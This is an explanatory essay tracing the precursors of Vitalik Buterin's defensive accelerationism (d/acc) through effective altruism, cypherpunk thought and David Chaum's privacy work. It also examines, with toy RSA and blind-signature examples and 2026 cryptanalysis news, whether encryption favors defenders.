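# The intellectual precursors of defensive accelerationism

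## What defensive accelerationism proposes and which debts it declares

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is a position on how societies should steer technology. Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed it in November 2023. He wants faster progress, especially in technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. He also wants that protection to work without giving any government or company more power. The "d" stands for defensive, and also for decentralized, democratic and differential. Most of its ideas are older than the name and come from the politics of cryptography, Ethereum itself and the philosophy of catastrophic risk.

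### Buterin and Ethereum

Buterin outlined Ethereum in a paper he wrote in late 2013, at nineteen. According to the publisher's description of his collected essays, *Proof of Stake*, Bitcoin had replaced government and corporate power over currency with power that users share, and Ethereum was meant to do the same for applications and organizations. Fortune (2023) ranked Ethereum as the second most valuable blockchain and described Buterin as a writer with influence well beyond cryptocurrency.

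A blockchain is a ledger that thousands of computers keep in common, with no bank holding a master version. Each new batch of entries, or block, includes a short mathematical fingerprint of the block before it. Altering an old entry breaks every later fingerprint, so the other computers reject the altered copy. Bitcoin uses its ledger to record who owns which coins. Ethereum's ledger also stores programs, known as smart contracts, which the network's computers run as written. For example, a smart contract can hold donations and let the donors withdraw them if a campaign misses its target. In an essay on Ethereum's ideals posted on 28 December, Buterin (2023) recalls that he first saw Ethereum as "Bitcoin plus smart contracts". He then describes it, together with related messaging and storage tools, as a shared hard drive that no corporation can lock people out of.

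Ownership on such a ledger depends on pairs of cryptographic keys. In older ciphers, the sender and receiver use the same secret key, so they first need a safe way to exchange it. Public-key encryption removes that problem by giving each person a public key to publish and a matching private key to keep secret. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the private key can unscramble it.

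A toy version of RSA, a public-key system from 1977, shows how this works. The owner multiplies the primes 3 and 11 and publishes the result, 33, along with an exponent, 3. A stranger who wants to send the message 4 computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The owner raises 31 to a private exponent, 7, and divides by 33, which leaves the original message, 4, as the remainder. An eavesdropper could work out the 7 by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, which is easy here. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, and their safety rests on the assumption that no attacker has a fast way to recover those primes, which can fail. Zvi (2026) reports in *AI #197* that in December 2026 US government agencies and companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

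The owner can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. Ethereum's computers use this check (with different mathematics from RSA) to confirm that an order to move money comes from the account's holder.

### The argument for d/acc

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto" praising technology and free markets. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement with a similar message, was gaining followers at the time. On 27 November Buterin (2023) replied to Andreessen in *My techno-optimism*, an essay of about 10,000 words, and agreed with much of the manifesto.

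Buterin begins with the benefits of technology. On a chart of life expectancy over the past century, the world wars and the Spanish flu appear as dips in a much larger rise. He concludes that we lose a great deal if technology is delayed by even a decade. But he thinks direction matters as well as speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead technology in the right direction. As evidence, he cites the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels, which improved because people worried about the climate spent decades working on them and funding the research.

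Buterin treats AI as a possible successor to humanity rather than just another tool, and therefore as an existential risk, one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In 2023 he put the chance of such an outcome from AI at about 10 percent. The following year he lowered it to 8 or 9 percent in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good.

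Many people who worry about AI would agree with Buterin up to this point but disagree about the remedy. Plans to avert an AI catastrophe often put one laboratory, agency or international consortium in charge of the dangerous technology, which Buterin considers another route to catastrophe. Distance, limited attention and soldiers who refused orders limited the power of past dictators. Automated surveillance and robot armies could remove all of those limits, perhaps permanently. When an 80,000 Hours interviewer traced his own trust in authority to growing up in Australia, Buterin pointed to his own origins in Russia.

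He also polled his followers on whether they would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolized by a single group. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. The samples were small and came from a cryptocurrency founder's followers, so the polls are better evidence about his audience than about the public.

The problem, then, is how to get protection without appointing a protector. Buterin's answer relies on the offense-defense balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend, given the available technology. By "attack" he means anything done against people's interests that they feel they must react to, including engineered viruses and online scams. He argues that where defense is easy, people can do without a strongman and freer forms of government survive. His examples include mountainous Switzerland and the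 highland societies of Zomia in Southeast Asia. He expects easy attack to lead to war and eventually to rule by the strongest.

In *d/acc*, a follow-up written thirteen months after the first essay, Buterin (2025) defines defensive accelerationism as the view that people should build technologies that "shift the offense/defense balance toward defense", and do so without handing more power to central authorities. He then tests the definition by removing one part at a time.

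- Without the defensive part, d/acc becomes a decentralized e/acc. Powerful tools spread widely and no single group rules at first. But if attacking is easy, sooner or later there is a catastrophe, or somebody takes over in the role of protector.
- Without decentralization, the center becomes a hazard itself. Buterin's example is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.
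- Without acceleration, people forgo the benefits of technology, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead.

The programme covers four fields. Macro-physical defense mostly means infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break. Biological defense includes vaccines, cheap tests and cleaner indoor air. The other two fields, cyber defense and info defense, are digital, and Buterin separates them by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Everyone agrees that a thief who breaks into a digital wallet is an attacker, so secure operating systems and hardware belong to cyber defense. People agree much less about who is spreading falsehoods, so tools for that problem belong to info defense. One example is Community Notes, which attaches corrections to posts on the social network X when users from opposing political camps rate the corrections helpful.

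Buterin concedes that the sorting of technologies is imperfect. Nuclear weapons favor offense, while he counts nuclear power as neutral, and a technology's role can change over time. He does not think unclear boundaries invalidate the principle, just as they do not invalidate the idea of freedom. In 2025 he said the most compelling criticism he had met was that, if superintelligent AI is only a few years away, slow work on vaccines and secure software will come too late, and someone must also slow down the dangerous work. He responded with proposals for legal liability and for a way to pause AI hardware worldwide.

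Defensive technology also needs funding. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist and writer Nielsen (2023) observed that Buterin rejects profit as a guide without specifying what changes to markets would do better. Nielsen added that safety is often a public good, meaning that many people benefit from it whether or not they pay for it, so markets supply too little. If most people in a town filter their air, for example, even those who bought no filter are less likely to be infected. Some defensive products can still attract investors. Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, opened a programme for d/acc companies in 2024 that gives it an option to invest $250,000 in each. In the 2025 essay, Buterin accepts that such investment won't be enough, because avoiding central points of control rules out many ordinary business models, and he treats new ways of funding public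 goods as essential to d/acc.

### A line of descent

Seven dates mark out the history behind these ideas.

- **1985:** The cryptographer David Chaum publishes a design for payments and credentials that would let people deal with organizations without leaving a trail that identifies them.
- **1988:** Timothy May, a former Intel physicist, writes "The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto", in which he predicts that encryption will put much of economic life beyond the reach of the state.
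- **1992:** May and others start the cypherpunk mailing list, whose members set out to protect privacy by writing and spreading cryptographic software.
- **2002:** The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes a paper that defines existential risk and recommends hastening protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.
- **2008:** Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto publishes the design of Bitcoin.
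- **2014–15:** Buterin presents Ethereum to the public, and the network goes live the following year.
- **2023:** Buterin proposes d/acc.

The order of these events is weak evidence of influence. Bostrom's paper appeared ten years after the cypherpunk list began, but that doesn't show he took his idea from the list.

### Three grades of evidence

The strongest evidence of influence is a stated debt, where an author writes that an idea came from a particular source. Documented contact is weaker. A record that two people met, corresponded or read each other shows that an idea could have passed between them, but only if the contact came early enough. Resemblance alone is the weakest evidence, since people who face the same problem can arrive at the same answer independently. Even stated debts need some care, because authors sometimes acknowledge a source out of courtesy or identify precursors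 only after forming the idea.

D/acc's clearest stated debt is to effective altruism. In the 2023 essay, Buterin writes that the idea of promoting defense-favoring technologies and discouraging offense-favoring ones has roots in that movement's literature, where it is called "differential technology development". He refers readers to a 2022 exposition by University of Oxford researchers. Because he credits a literature, it is unclear from the passage how much he took directly from Bostrom. Nielsen, writing two days after the essay appeared, also read it as an account of what it would mean to take differential technology development seriously.

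Buterin also acknowledges drawing on his experience in Ethereum. He had advised Gitcoin Grants, a series of funding rounds for public goods, and learned from a dispute there that decentralized groups find it much harder to penalize harm than to reward benefit.

Buterin states his debt to cryptocurrency as a whole later, in the 2025 essay. It calls d/acc "an extension of the underlying values of crypto" to other areas of technology, and lists those values as decentralization, censorship resistance and an open global economy and society. He was partly recruiting, since the same passage describes crypto communities as natural early users of d/acc technology. But the 2023 essay had already presented zero-knowledge proofs as an excellent example of d/acc principles. These proofs let someone prove a statement while revealing nothing else, for example that they are a citizen of a country without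 revealing which citizen they are.

The case for cypherpunk influence on d/acc is indirect. Buterin's December 2023 essay sets a "cypherpunk" future as its goal, but it is about Ethereum and never mentions d/acc, a term he had coined a month earlier. Still, the values it lists overlap heavily with those of d/acc, including that applications should keep working even if their developers disappear and that no central actor should be able to block a user. The stated links are from cypherpunk ideals to Ethereum and from the values of crypto to d/acc. A link from the cypherpunks to d/acc has to be inferred from these two, though the inference seems safe. *My techno-optimism* contains a more direct trace of cypherpunk thinking. In it, Buterin cites the economist David Friedman's book *Future Imperfect* for a hope Buterin had long held, that cryptography would keep online life private even as cameras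 recorded the physical world.

Buterin was in contact with people who study AI risk before d/acc existed. 80,000 Hours first interviewed him in 2019. In the 2023 essay, he thanks Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who funds research on existential risk, for feedback and review. It is unknown what, if anything, their feedback changed.

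Other contacts came too late to explain where the idea originated. In November 2024 Devcon, Ethereum's developer conference, held a day of talks on the theme, which Buterin (2024), among others, opened to a wider audience in *The d/acc Vision*. The economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado joined him on stage for the *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024). There is earlier evidence for these two, since the 2023 essay thanks Dourado for feedback and links to Hanson's response to Andreessen. The same caution about dates applies to the writer Scott Alexander. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, dated 5 December 2026, covers an essay in which Buterin replies to Alexander and opposes a plan for a supposedly safe company to seek a decisive lead in AI. The article is good evidence that Buterin still holds his 2023 position, but it doesn't show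 what he had taken from Alexander by then.

Some of the ancestors Buterin names are better classed as resemblances. In 2025 he writes that d/acc "echoes" a classical liberal tradition, and mentions John Stuart Mill on liberty and education, and Stewart Brand, the editor of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, on access to tools. He does not say that he got the idea from either man. He does knowingly take the frame of "empowerment" from Europe's Pirate Parties of the late 2000s. Near the end of the 2023 essay, he tells e/accs and solarpunks that d/acc is a subspecies of what they already believe, and makes similar appeals to libertarians and public health advocates. These invitations to join are no evidence that he learned the idea from them.

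## The cypherpunk claim that encryption favors defenders

The cypherpunks believed that encryption lets a person with an ordinary computer keep a secret from a superpower. They made this claim about the offense-defense balance some thirty years before Buterin built a programme around the idea. If they were right, encryption already gives defenders the kind of advantage that supporters of d/acc want from technology in general.

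Timothy May made an early version of this claim in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, where he predicted that networks would soon let two people talk, trade and negotiate contracts without either learning the other's legal name. He expected governments to resist and fail, because faster computers would make the tools affordable and "essentially unstoppable". John Gilmore, another early member of the movement, said in 1991 that he wanted privacy guaranteed "with physics and mathematics, not with laws" (quoted in Ramiro and de Queiroz, *Cypherpunk*, 2022).

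May's manifesto barely explains why encryption should hold up against governments. Julian Assange, who wrote for the cypherpunk list before he founded WikiLeaks, tried to explain it. In *Cypherpunks*, Assange (2012) starts from the view that states run on force and will use their control of cables and servers to extend it over the internet. But he thinks the universe has a useful property: "It is easier to encrypt information than it is to decrypt it." He compares this to the discovery that nuclear weapons are possible, since neither fact was obvious beforehand and both changed what force can achieve. A government can threaten or jail as many people as it likes, but "no amount of coercive force will ever solve a math problem".

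The argument needs four premises:

1. Some mathematical problems are easy to set and very hard to solve.
2. Defenders can cheaply put such a problem between attackers and whatever they want to protect.
3. Attackers have no easier way in.
4. The people who get this protection are the ones who ought to have it.

Without the last premise, the argument shows only that encryption favors whoever uses it.

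### How large the gap is

A 128-bit key is a string of 128 zeros and ones, so a shared-key cipher that uses one has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker who tests a billion billion (10¹⁸) keys a second needs about 10¹³ years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. The defender's computer, which has the key, encrypts a block of data in nanoseconds.

A longer key also widens the gap between the attacker's work and the defender's. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In AES, the standard symmetric cipher, going from 128 to 256 bits squares the number of keys an attacker must search, while the defender's computer performs 14 rounds of scrambling instead of 10.

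Public-key systems have a smaller margin, because the published key gives the attacker something to work on. To break RSA, it is enough to factor the public number N. The best published method for large numbers, the general number field sieve, takes a number of steps that grows roughly as

exp[1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)]

The expression in brackets comes to 56.74 for an 896-bit N and 81.02 for a 2048-bit N. The difference is 24.28, so the longer key is about e^24.28, or 3.5 × 10¹⁰, times harder to factor. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on the system, gives the same figure. With ordinary arithmetic, the work of using a private key grows with the cube of its length, so the longer key requires only about (2048/896)³, or 12, times as much work from the defender.

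In September 2026, an 896-bit number was factored after ten days of computing, which Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, puts at about 30 GPU-years (a GPU is the kind of chip that trains AI models). Multiplying that by the ratio above, 3.5 × 10¹⁰, gives roughly a trillion GPU-years for one 2048-bit key, so a million GPUs would need about a million years. This is an extrapolation, because the formula leaves out smaller terms, but even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, a million GPUs would still need about ten thousand years.

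Defenders can also get this protection for free. Lee points out in *the universe believes in encryption* that free software has put strong encryption into every major operating system and web browser. An encryption program is unusual among defensive technologies because another copy costs almost nothing, whereas a city wall costs more the more people it encloses.

### Hardness without proof

All of these numbers assume that the attacker has no better method than the published ones. Nobody has proved that for any cipher in everyday use. (The one-time pad is provably unbreakable, but it needs a random key as long as the message, and a new one every time.)

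A proof that public-key encryption is secure would settle whether P equals NP, the most famous open question in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the time grows only as some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of problems whose answers a computer can check quickly. Finding an RSA private key is an NP problem, because anyone can check a key by multiplying two primes together. If P equals NP, some reasonably fast method finds every such key. Most computer scientists think P and NP differ, but even a proof of that would not show that RSA is safe. It would show that some instances of some NP problems are hard, whereas a cipher is secure only if nearly every randomly chosen key is hard to find. Attackers can also exploit the mathematical structure of factoring, which is how the number field sieve works so much faster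 than trial and error.

Cryptographers rely on a long record of failed attacks rather than on proof. In 2026 a similar record proved misleading for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n whole numbers add up to zero. A known method takes about n² steps, and theorists widely believed that no method could lower the exponent below 2. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, reprints a two-year-old draft that gives reasons for this belief. The first is that many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, which the draft calls "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting. In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted the conjecture in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, working from a proof that an Anthropic model had produced. The new method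 lowers the exponent only slightly, to 1.9992.

A more prominent conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was disproved the same month. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver gets a list of conditions, such as "A or B or not C", and has to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all of them. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 method that cuts the base of the exponential from 2 to 1.618, which reduces 10³⁰ to about 8 × 10²⁰. The hypothesis was that no method can do better than this kind of improvement, so that for some fixed c above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the worst puzzles with n variables. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-generated algorithm that does better. In OpenAI's, the exponent grows like n × log log n /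 √(log n), which eventually drops below any fixed fraction of n.

Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of the new algorithm with the best bound starts to differ from plain trial and error only on puzzles with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe has only around 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Fortnow adds in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm does not speed up NP problems in general, because rewriting them as 3-SAT puzzles adds too many variables. P versus NP is still open, since the hypothesis would have implied that P and NP differ, but its failure does not imply that they are equal.

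The refutation affects the cypherpunk argument only indirectly, since it doesn't break any cipher. It weakens the inference from "nobody has found a fast method" to "there isn't one". The strength of that inference depends on who has looked, and for fifty years that was a fairly small community of human specialists. Their failures are weaker evidence about what AI systems will find.

### The ciphers people actually use

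Two other results from the autumn of 2026 concern RSA. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu announced on 3 September that he had factored an 862-bit number. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis published the factors of an 896-bit number in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). He had found them with the help of Anthropic's Claude, which adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that the GPUs were otherwise idle and that 2048-bit keys remain out of reach for conventional computers. By the sieve formula, the 896-bit number took about seven times the work of the 2020 record, and a 2048-bit key would take about 35 billion times the work of the 896-bit number.

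Shorter keys are at real risk. The same formula implies that a 1024-bit key is only about 30 times harder to factor than Weis's number. That is roughly 900 GPU-years of work, which a company with 10,000 GPUs could finish in about a month. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, made attacks on these keys easier still. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two findings, one that makes signatures easier to forge and another that makes keys easier to factor. Neither threatens keys of 2048 bits or more. Up to this point the cypherpunk claim holds quite well, because defenders who had already moved to longer keys stayed safe as attackers improved.

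Then in December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there, and longer keys may not fix them. The companies reported them to the US government, see no immediate threat to the public and are withholding the details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects reactions from better-informed people. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the other main family of public-key systems. Ethereum's account signatures use elliptic curves.

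The factor of 3.5 × 10¹⁰ is the margin against the best *published* attack. If a secret attack is better, the true margin is smaller, and outsiders cannot tell by how much.

Quantum computers threaten ciphers with a shared key less than they threaten RSA. A quantum computer could factor RSA numbers quickly with Shor's algorithm, if anyone could build a large enough machine. *Is RSA broken?* lists 21 as the largest number factored that way so far. Against a shared 128-bit key, a quantum computer could use only Grover's algorithm, which cuts 2¹²⁸ guesses to about 2⁶⁴ steps. But those steps have to happen one after another, and using four times as many machines only halves the time. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, argues that 128-bit AES therefore remains safe. The US standards agency NIST agrees, and uses 128-bit AES as the benchmark for judging new schemes.

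The replacements for RSA and elliptic curves mostly rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Their security depends on how hard it is to find certain nearby points in such a grid. NIST's two main standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. The December weaknesses do not touch them. Their hardness is an assumption too, though, and AI systems have been testing it as well:

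- In July an AI-found attack roughly halved the security, measured in bits, of HAWK, a candidate for a future standard. Cutting 128 bits to 64 would divide the attacker's work by about 10¹⁹. According to Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), doubling HAWK's key sizes could in theory restore the loss, but that would throw away the efficiency that was the reason for having HAWK at all.
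- In November Anthropic published a quantum attack on the type of lattice that NIST's standards use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the work of a panel of cryptographers that reviews such claims, found that against ML-KEM and ML-DSA the attack would need vastly more computation than older attacks that are already hopeless. It matters because it shows that scaling these standards up would buy less protection against quantum computers than people had thought.

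The panel expects the attack to improve but still recommends moving to the new standards without delay. It also advises combining schemes based on different mathematics and designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace a broken scheme.

The move to quantum-resistant encryption is far from complete. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems on 2 December to speed up, a month before a 1 January deadline. NIST plans to deprecate the old public-key systems in 2030 and disallow them in 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their migrations to take several years but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

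A cipher costs almost nothing to run, but replacing one across banks, phones, power stations and blockchains takes years. The delay helps attackers, because a new cipher can't protect data they have already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic to read once they can. Someone who encrypts a medical record today therefore needs the cipher to hold for decades.

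The defenders' head start in December also depended on institutions. Two companies found the flaws, told a government and kept quiet in public while others prepared. The cypherpunks hoped that mathematics would make such reliance on large organizations unnecessary.

### Ways round the mathematics

Even a perfect cipher protects a message only while it is encrypted. The sender writes it and the recipient reads it in plain text, so an attacker who controls either device doesn't need to break the cipher. Scott Aaronson argues in his post *NSA* that even if the agency had a secret mathematical method for breaking encryption, it would probably find the method expensive to run, and would still prefer to slip backdoors into software and weaknesses into standards.

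Assange knew that an attacker who couldn't break the encryption might still get the key by force from someone who knew it. Before WikiLeaks, he wrote a "deniable" encryption system called Rubberhose, named after a cryptographers' joke about beating the key out of someone with a rubber hose. Deniable encryption is a sensible precaution against this, since it lets the owner of a disk give up one password while hiding the existence of other data.

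His book documents several more. In December 2010 Visa, MasterCard, PayPal and Bank of America stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, and Amazon removed it from its servers. Border agents repeatedly detained Jacob Appelbaum, one of the book's co-authors, and confiscated his equipment. None of this involved breaking a cipher. WikiLeaks stayed online because volunteers copied its site to other machines, a defense that owed more to numbers than to encryption. (The payment blockade is the sort of problem that Bitcoin and later Ethereum were meant to solve.)

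Buterin offers more encouraging evidence. Hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency are protected by private keys, and anyone who steals a key can take the money anonymously. This is about as large a standing reward for breaking into computers as has ever existed. More has been lost than he would like, but most of it has remained safe for over a decade. This supports the view that careful people can secure their devices, but it is weaker evidence that hospitals or town councils can, because they have many more machines and less reason to think about keys.

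Attacks on those ordinary organizations rose in the autumn of 2026. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. AI probably played a part in many of these breaches.

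The British agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This counts against the idea that AI has already given attackers a permanent advantage. But this kind of defense differs from encryption because it depends on thousands of organizations installing updates, limiting who can log in to what and keeping backups, every week. An attacker needs only one of them to fail. When AI makes each attempt cheaper, attackers can try more targets, while defenders' costs do not automatically fall to match.

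### Whom encryption protects

May concedes in his manifesto that criminals will also use encryption, that national secrets and stolen goods will be traded, and that anonymous markets will make assassination and extortion possible. He thought none of this would stop the technology from spreading. That prediction may be correct, but it doesn't establish whether the spread is good.

Ransomware is the clearest case of encryption helping the attacker. The malicious program creates a new key on the victim's computer, encrypts the files with it, then encrypts that key with the attacker's public key and deletes the unencrypted copy of the key. By the same arithmetic as earlier in this section, the victim would now need 10¹³ years to guess the key. The cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung described this scheme in 1996 using only standard public-key methods, so no one could weaken the criminals'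 encryption without weakening everyone else's.

Encryption doesn't make criminals untouchable either, because their endpoints can be weak too. In 2021 a ransomware gang forced the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, to shut it down and pay 75 bitcoin. A month later the US Justice Department seized most of the money using a private key the FBI had obtained.

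Many uses of encryption are harder to judge than those by criminals or dissidents. Transcend's *How Cryptography Is a Key Weapon in the Fight against Empire States* (2013), a reprinted article by Assange, says that encryption can help smaller states fend off the ambitions of larger ones. Small democracies may welcome that protection, but small dictatorships get it too, and their citizens might prefer that someone could read their governments' orders. WikiLeaks stood for "privacy for the weak, transparency for the powerful", but encryption works the same way for both groups.

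In his 2015 essay *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway argued that cryptography rearranges power. Ramiro and de Queiroz report that he criticized scientists, including cryptographers, for having too long denied any connection between their work and social values, and praised the cypherpunks, who had spent years working where cryptography meets politics. His view implies that different kinds of cryptography can move power in different directions. One of his examples is identity-based encryption, in which a person's email address can serve as the public key. This is convenient because nobody has to look up a key, but a central authority has to generate all the private keys, so it can read everyone's messages. Such a system may protect its users very well from strangers but not from whoever runs it.

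Rogaway's point fits d/acc better than Assange's does. Assange writes as though encryption inherently favored the individual. By Buterin's definition, identity-based encryption is defensive but not decentralized. That definition doesn't settle what to do about ransomware, however. The best protection against ransomware is a good backup, a more ordinary defensive technology.

### From encryption to other technologies

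D/acc generalizes the cypherpunk claim, roughly as follows. Encryption made defense easier in one area because particular people chose to invent it, write the software and give it away. So the offense-defense balance depends partly on what people choose to build, and they could choose to build things that favor defense in other areas too.

Encryption shows that technologies favoring defenders are possible, which refutes the idea that progress always helps the attacker. But it gives no reason to expect advantages of similar size elsewhere, because its advantage comes from features that are rare outside mathematics. The defender chooses the problem and its size, the attacker has to solve that exact problem or find a way around it, and a small increase in the defender's effort enormously increases the attacker's.

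Cleaner indoor air, one of Buterin's favorite defenses against pandemics, scales less well than encryption. If an infected person breathes out virus at a steady rate in a well-mixed room, doubling the supply of clean air roughly halves the concentration of virus, so cutting it a thousandfold takes about a thousand times as much clean air. Adding just ten bits to a shared encryption key makes an attacker's search about a thousand times longer. Vaccines face a different difficulty, because an attacker who engineers a virus chooses which one to release, and defenders then have to identify it, make doses and vaccinate people.

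Biological defense has a different advantage, because an epidemic grows only if each case infects more than one other person on average. If each case would normally infect three, cutting transmission by a little over two thirds makes the outbreak shrink. A modest, linear improvement can therefore be enough to stop an epidemic from growing. The case for air filters may be a good one, but it has to rest on epidemiology, not on the success of RSA.

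The analogy is weakest for persuasion. A computer can reject every message that lacks the right key, but people can't reject every unfamiliar claim and still learn. A digital signature can show who sent a message, but not whether the message is true. Tools such as Community Notes depend on agreement between political camps, and a determined group can ignore that agreement or try to manipulate it. Buterin admits that he could fairly be accused of shoehorning when he files some of these tools under "defense", since their main use is to help well-meaning people reach a consensus.

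## Privacy as something programmers build

Encryption hides the contents of a message, but the phone company still knows who called whom, and the bank who paid whom. In *Security without Identification*, Chaum (1985) considered such records a subtler problem than eavesdropping. He warned that organizations were laying the foundation for a "dossier society", in which computers could infer people's habits, whereabouts and associations from their ordinary purchases.

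Chaum worried that separate records about a person could be linked. A clinic's records or a bookshop's may do little harm alone, but if both list a person under the same identity number, or the same name and date of birth, anyone who obtains both can merge them. He also expected people to change their behavior simply because they couldn't be sure who would see the records.

Chaum took the organizations' problem seriously too. They lose money to bad checks and false credentials, and their obvious response is to identify everyone more thoroughly. He wanted a system that would protect both individuals and organizations. Each person would carry a card-sized computer, bought or built by its owner, that used a different pseudonym with every organization. In one of his illustrations, a person is number 451 to one organization and 314 to another. The first organization certifies a fact about 451,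 and the person's card turns the certificate into one about 314. The second organization can check it without learning of 451.

Chaum thought the choice was urgent because whichever kind of system came first would gather momentum and become hard to reverse. He expected systems based on identification to concentrate economic power and thought his own might disperse it. Buterin's case for d/acc resembles this argument.

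### Signing without seeing

Chaum's payment system depends on a bank that can sign a banknote without seeing it. He explains this with an envelope lined with carbon paper. A customer seals a blank slip inside and hands the envelope to the bank, which takes a dollar from the customer's account and stamps the outside "worth one dollar". The carbon paper copies the stamp onto the slip, which the customer later takes out and spends. When a shop deposits the slip, the bank recognizes its own stamp but can't tell which envelope the slip came from.

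The digital version, a blind signature, can use RSA. Suppose the bank's modulus is 55 (5 × 11), its public exponent is 3 and its private exponent is 27. Each step keeps only the remainder after dividing by 55.

1. The customer chooses 2 as the number of the note and 6 as a secret blinding factor. 6³ is 216, which leaves 51, and 2 × 51 is 102, which leaves 47. The customer sends the bank 47.
2. The bank takes a dollar from the customer's account, raises 47 to the power 27 and returns the remainder, 53.
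3. The customer removes the blinding factor by dividing by 6. In this arithmetic that means multiplying by 46, because 6 × 46 leaves 1. 53 × 46 is 2438, which leaves 18.
4. The customer pays a shop with the pair (2, 18). The shop cubes 18 to get 5832, which leaves 2, so 18 is the bank's valid signature on note 2.

The method works because the private exponent undoes the public one. Signing 2 × 6³ gives 6 times the signature on 2, and the customer can divide out the 6.

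The bank has seen only 47 and 53. When note 2 comes back from the shop, the bank can't match it to this withdrawal, because other notes fit equally well. If the customer had chosen note 3 and blinding factor 34, the bank would also have seen 47, since 34³ leaves 34 and 3 × 34 leaves 47. For any withdrawal and any note the bank has signed, exactly one blinding factor connects them, and all factors are equally likely.

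Chaum therefore calls this privacy unconditional. An attacker who could factor the bank's modulus could forge money but still couldn't work out who had spent which note. This protection is stronger than what encryption gives a message. If the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 do affect RSA, they could expose messages recorded years ago but would not reveal who made old payments in Chaum's system.

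A working system needs two more safeguards. With the numbers above, anyone could pick 18, cube it and claim that the bank had signed note 2. Chaum prevents this by requiring note numbers of two hundred digits in which the second half repeats the first, a pattern a forger would almost never produce by chance. Because numbers are easy to copy, the bank also keeps a list of the notes it has accepted and refuses any presented again.

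The design hides the payer's identity better than the recipient's. Organizations can't trace a payment without the payer's help, but a payer who reveals a note's number lets the bank trace the account that deposited it. An extortionist who deposits the money therefore risks arrest. Chaum thought this traceability would make his system unattractive for bribery and extortion.

Chaum's system still needed a bank willing to sign. His company, DigiCash, persuaded only a few and went bankrupt in 1998.

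### Hughes and the duty to write code

Eric Hughes, a mathematician who had worked briefly for Chaum in Amsterdam, co-founded the cypherpunk list. *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, which he wrote in March 1993, defines privacy as "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world". It distinguishes a private matter, which a person doesn't want the whole world to know, from a secret, which they don't want anyone to know. Someone who buys a magazine with cash isn't hiding the purchase from the clerk, but the clerk doesn't need to know their name.

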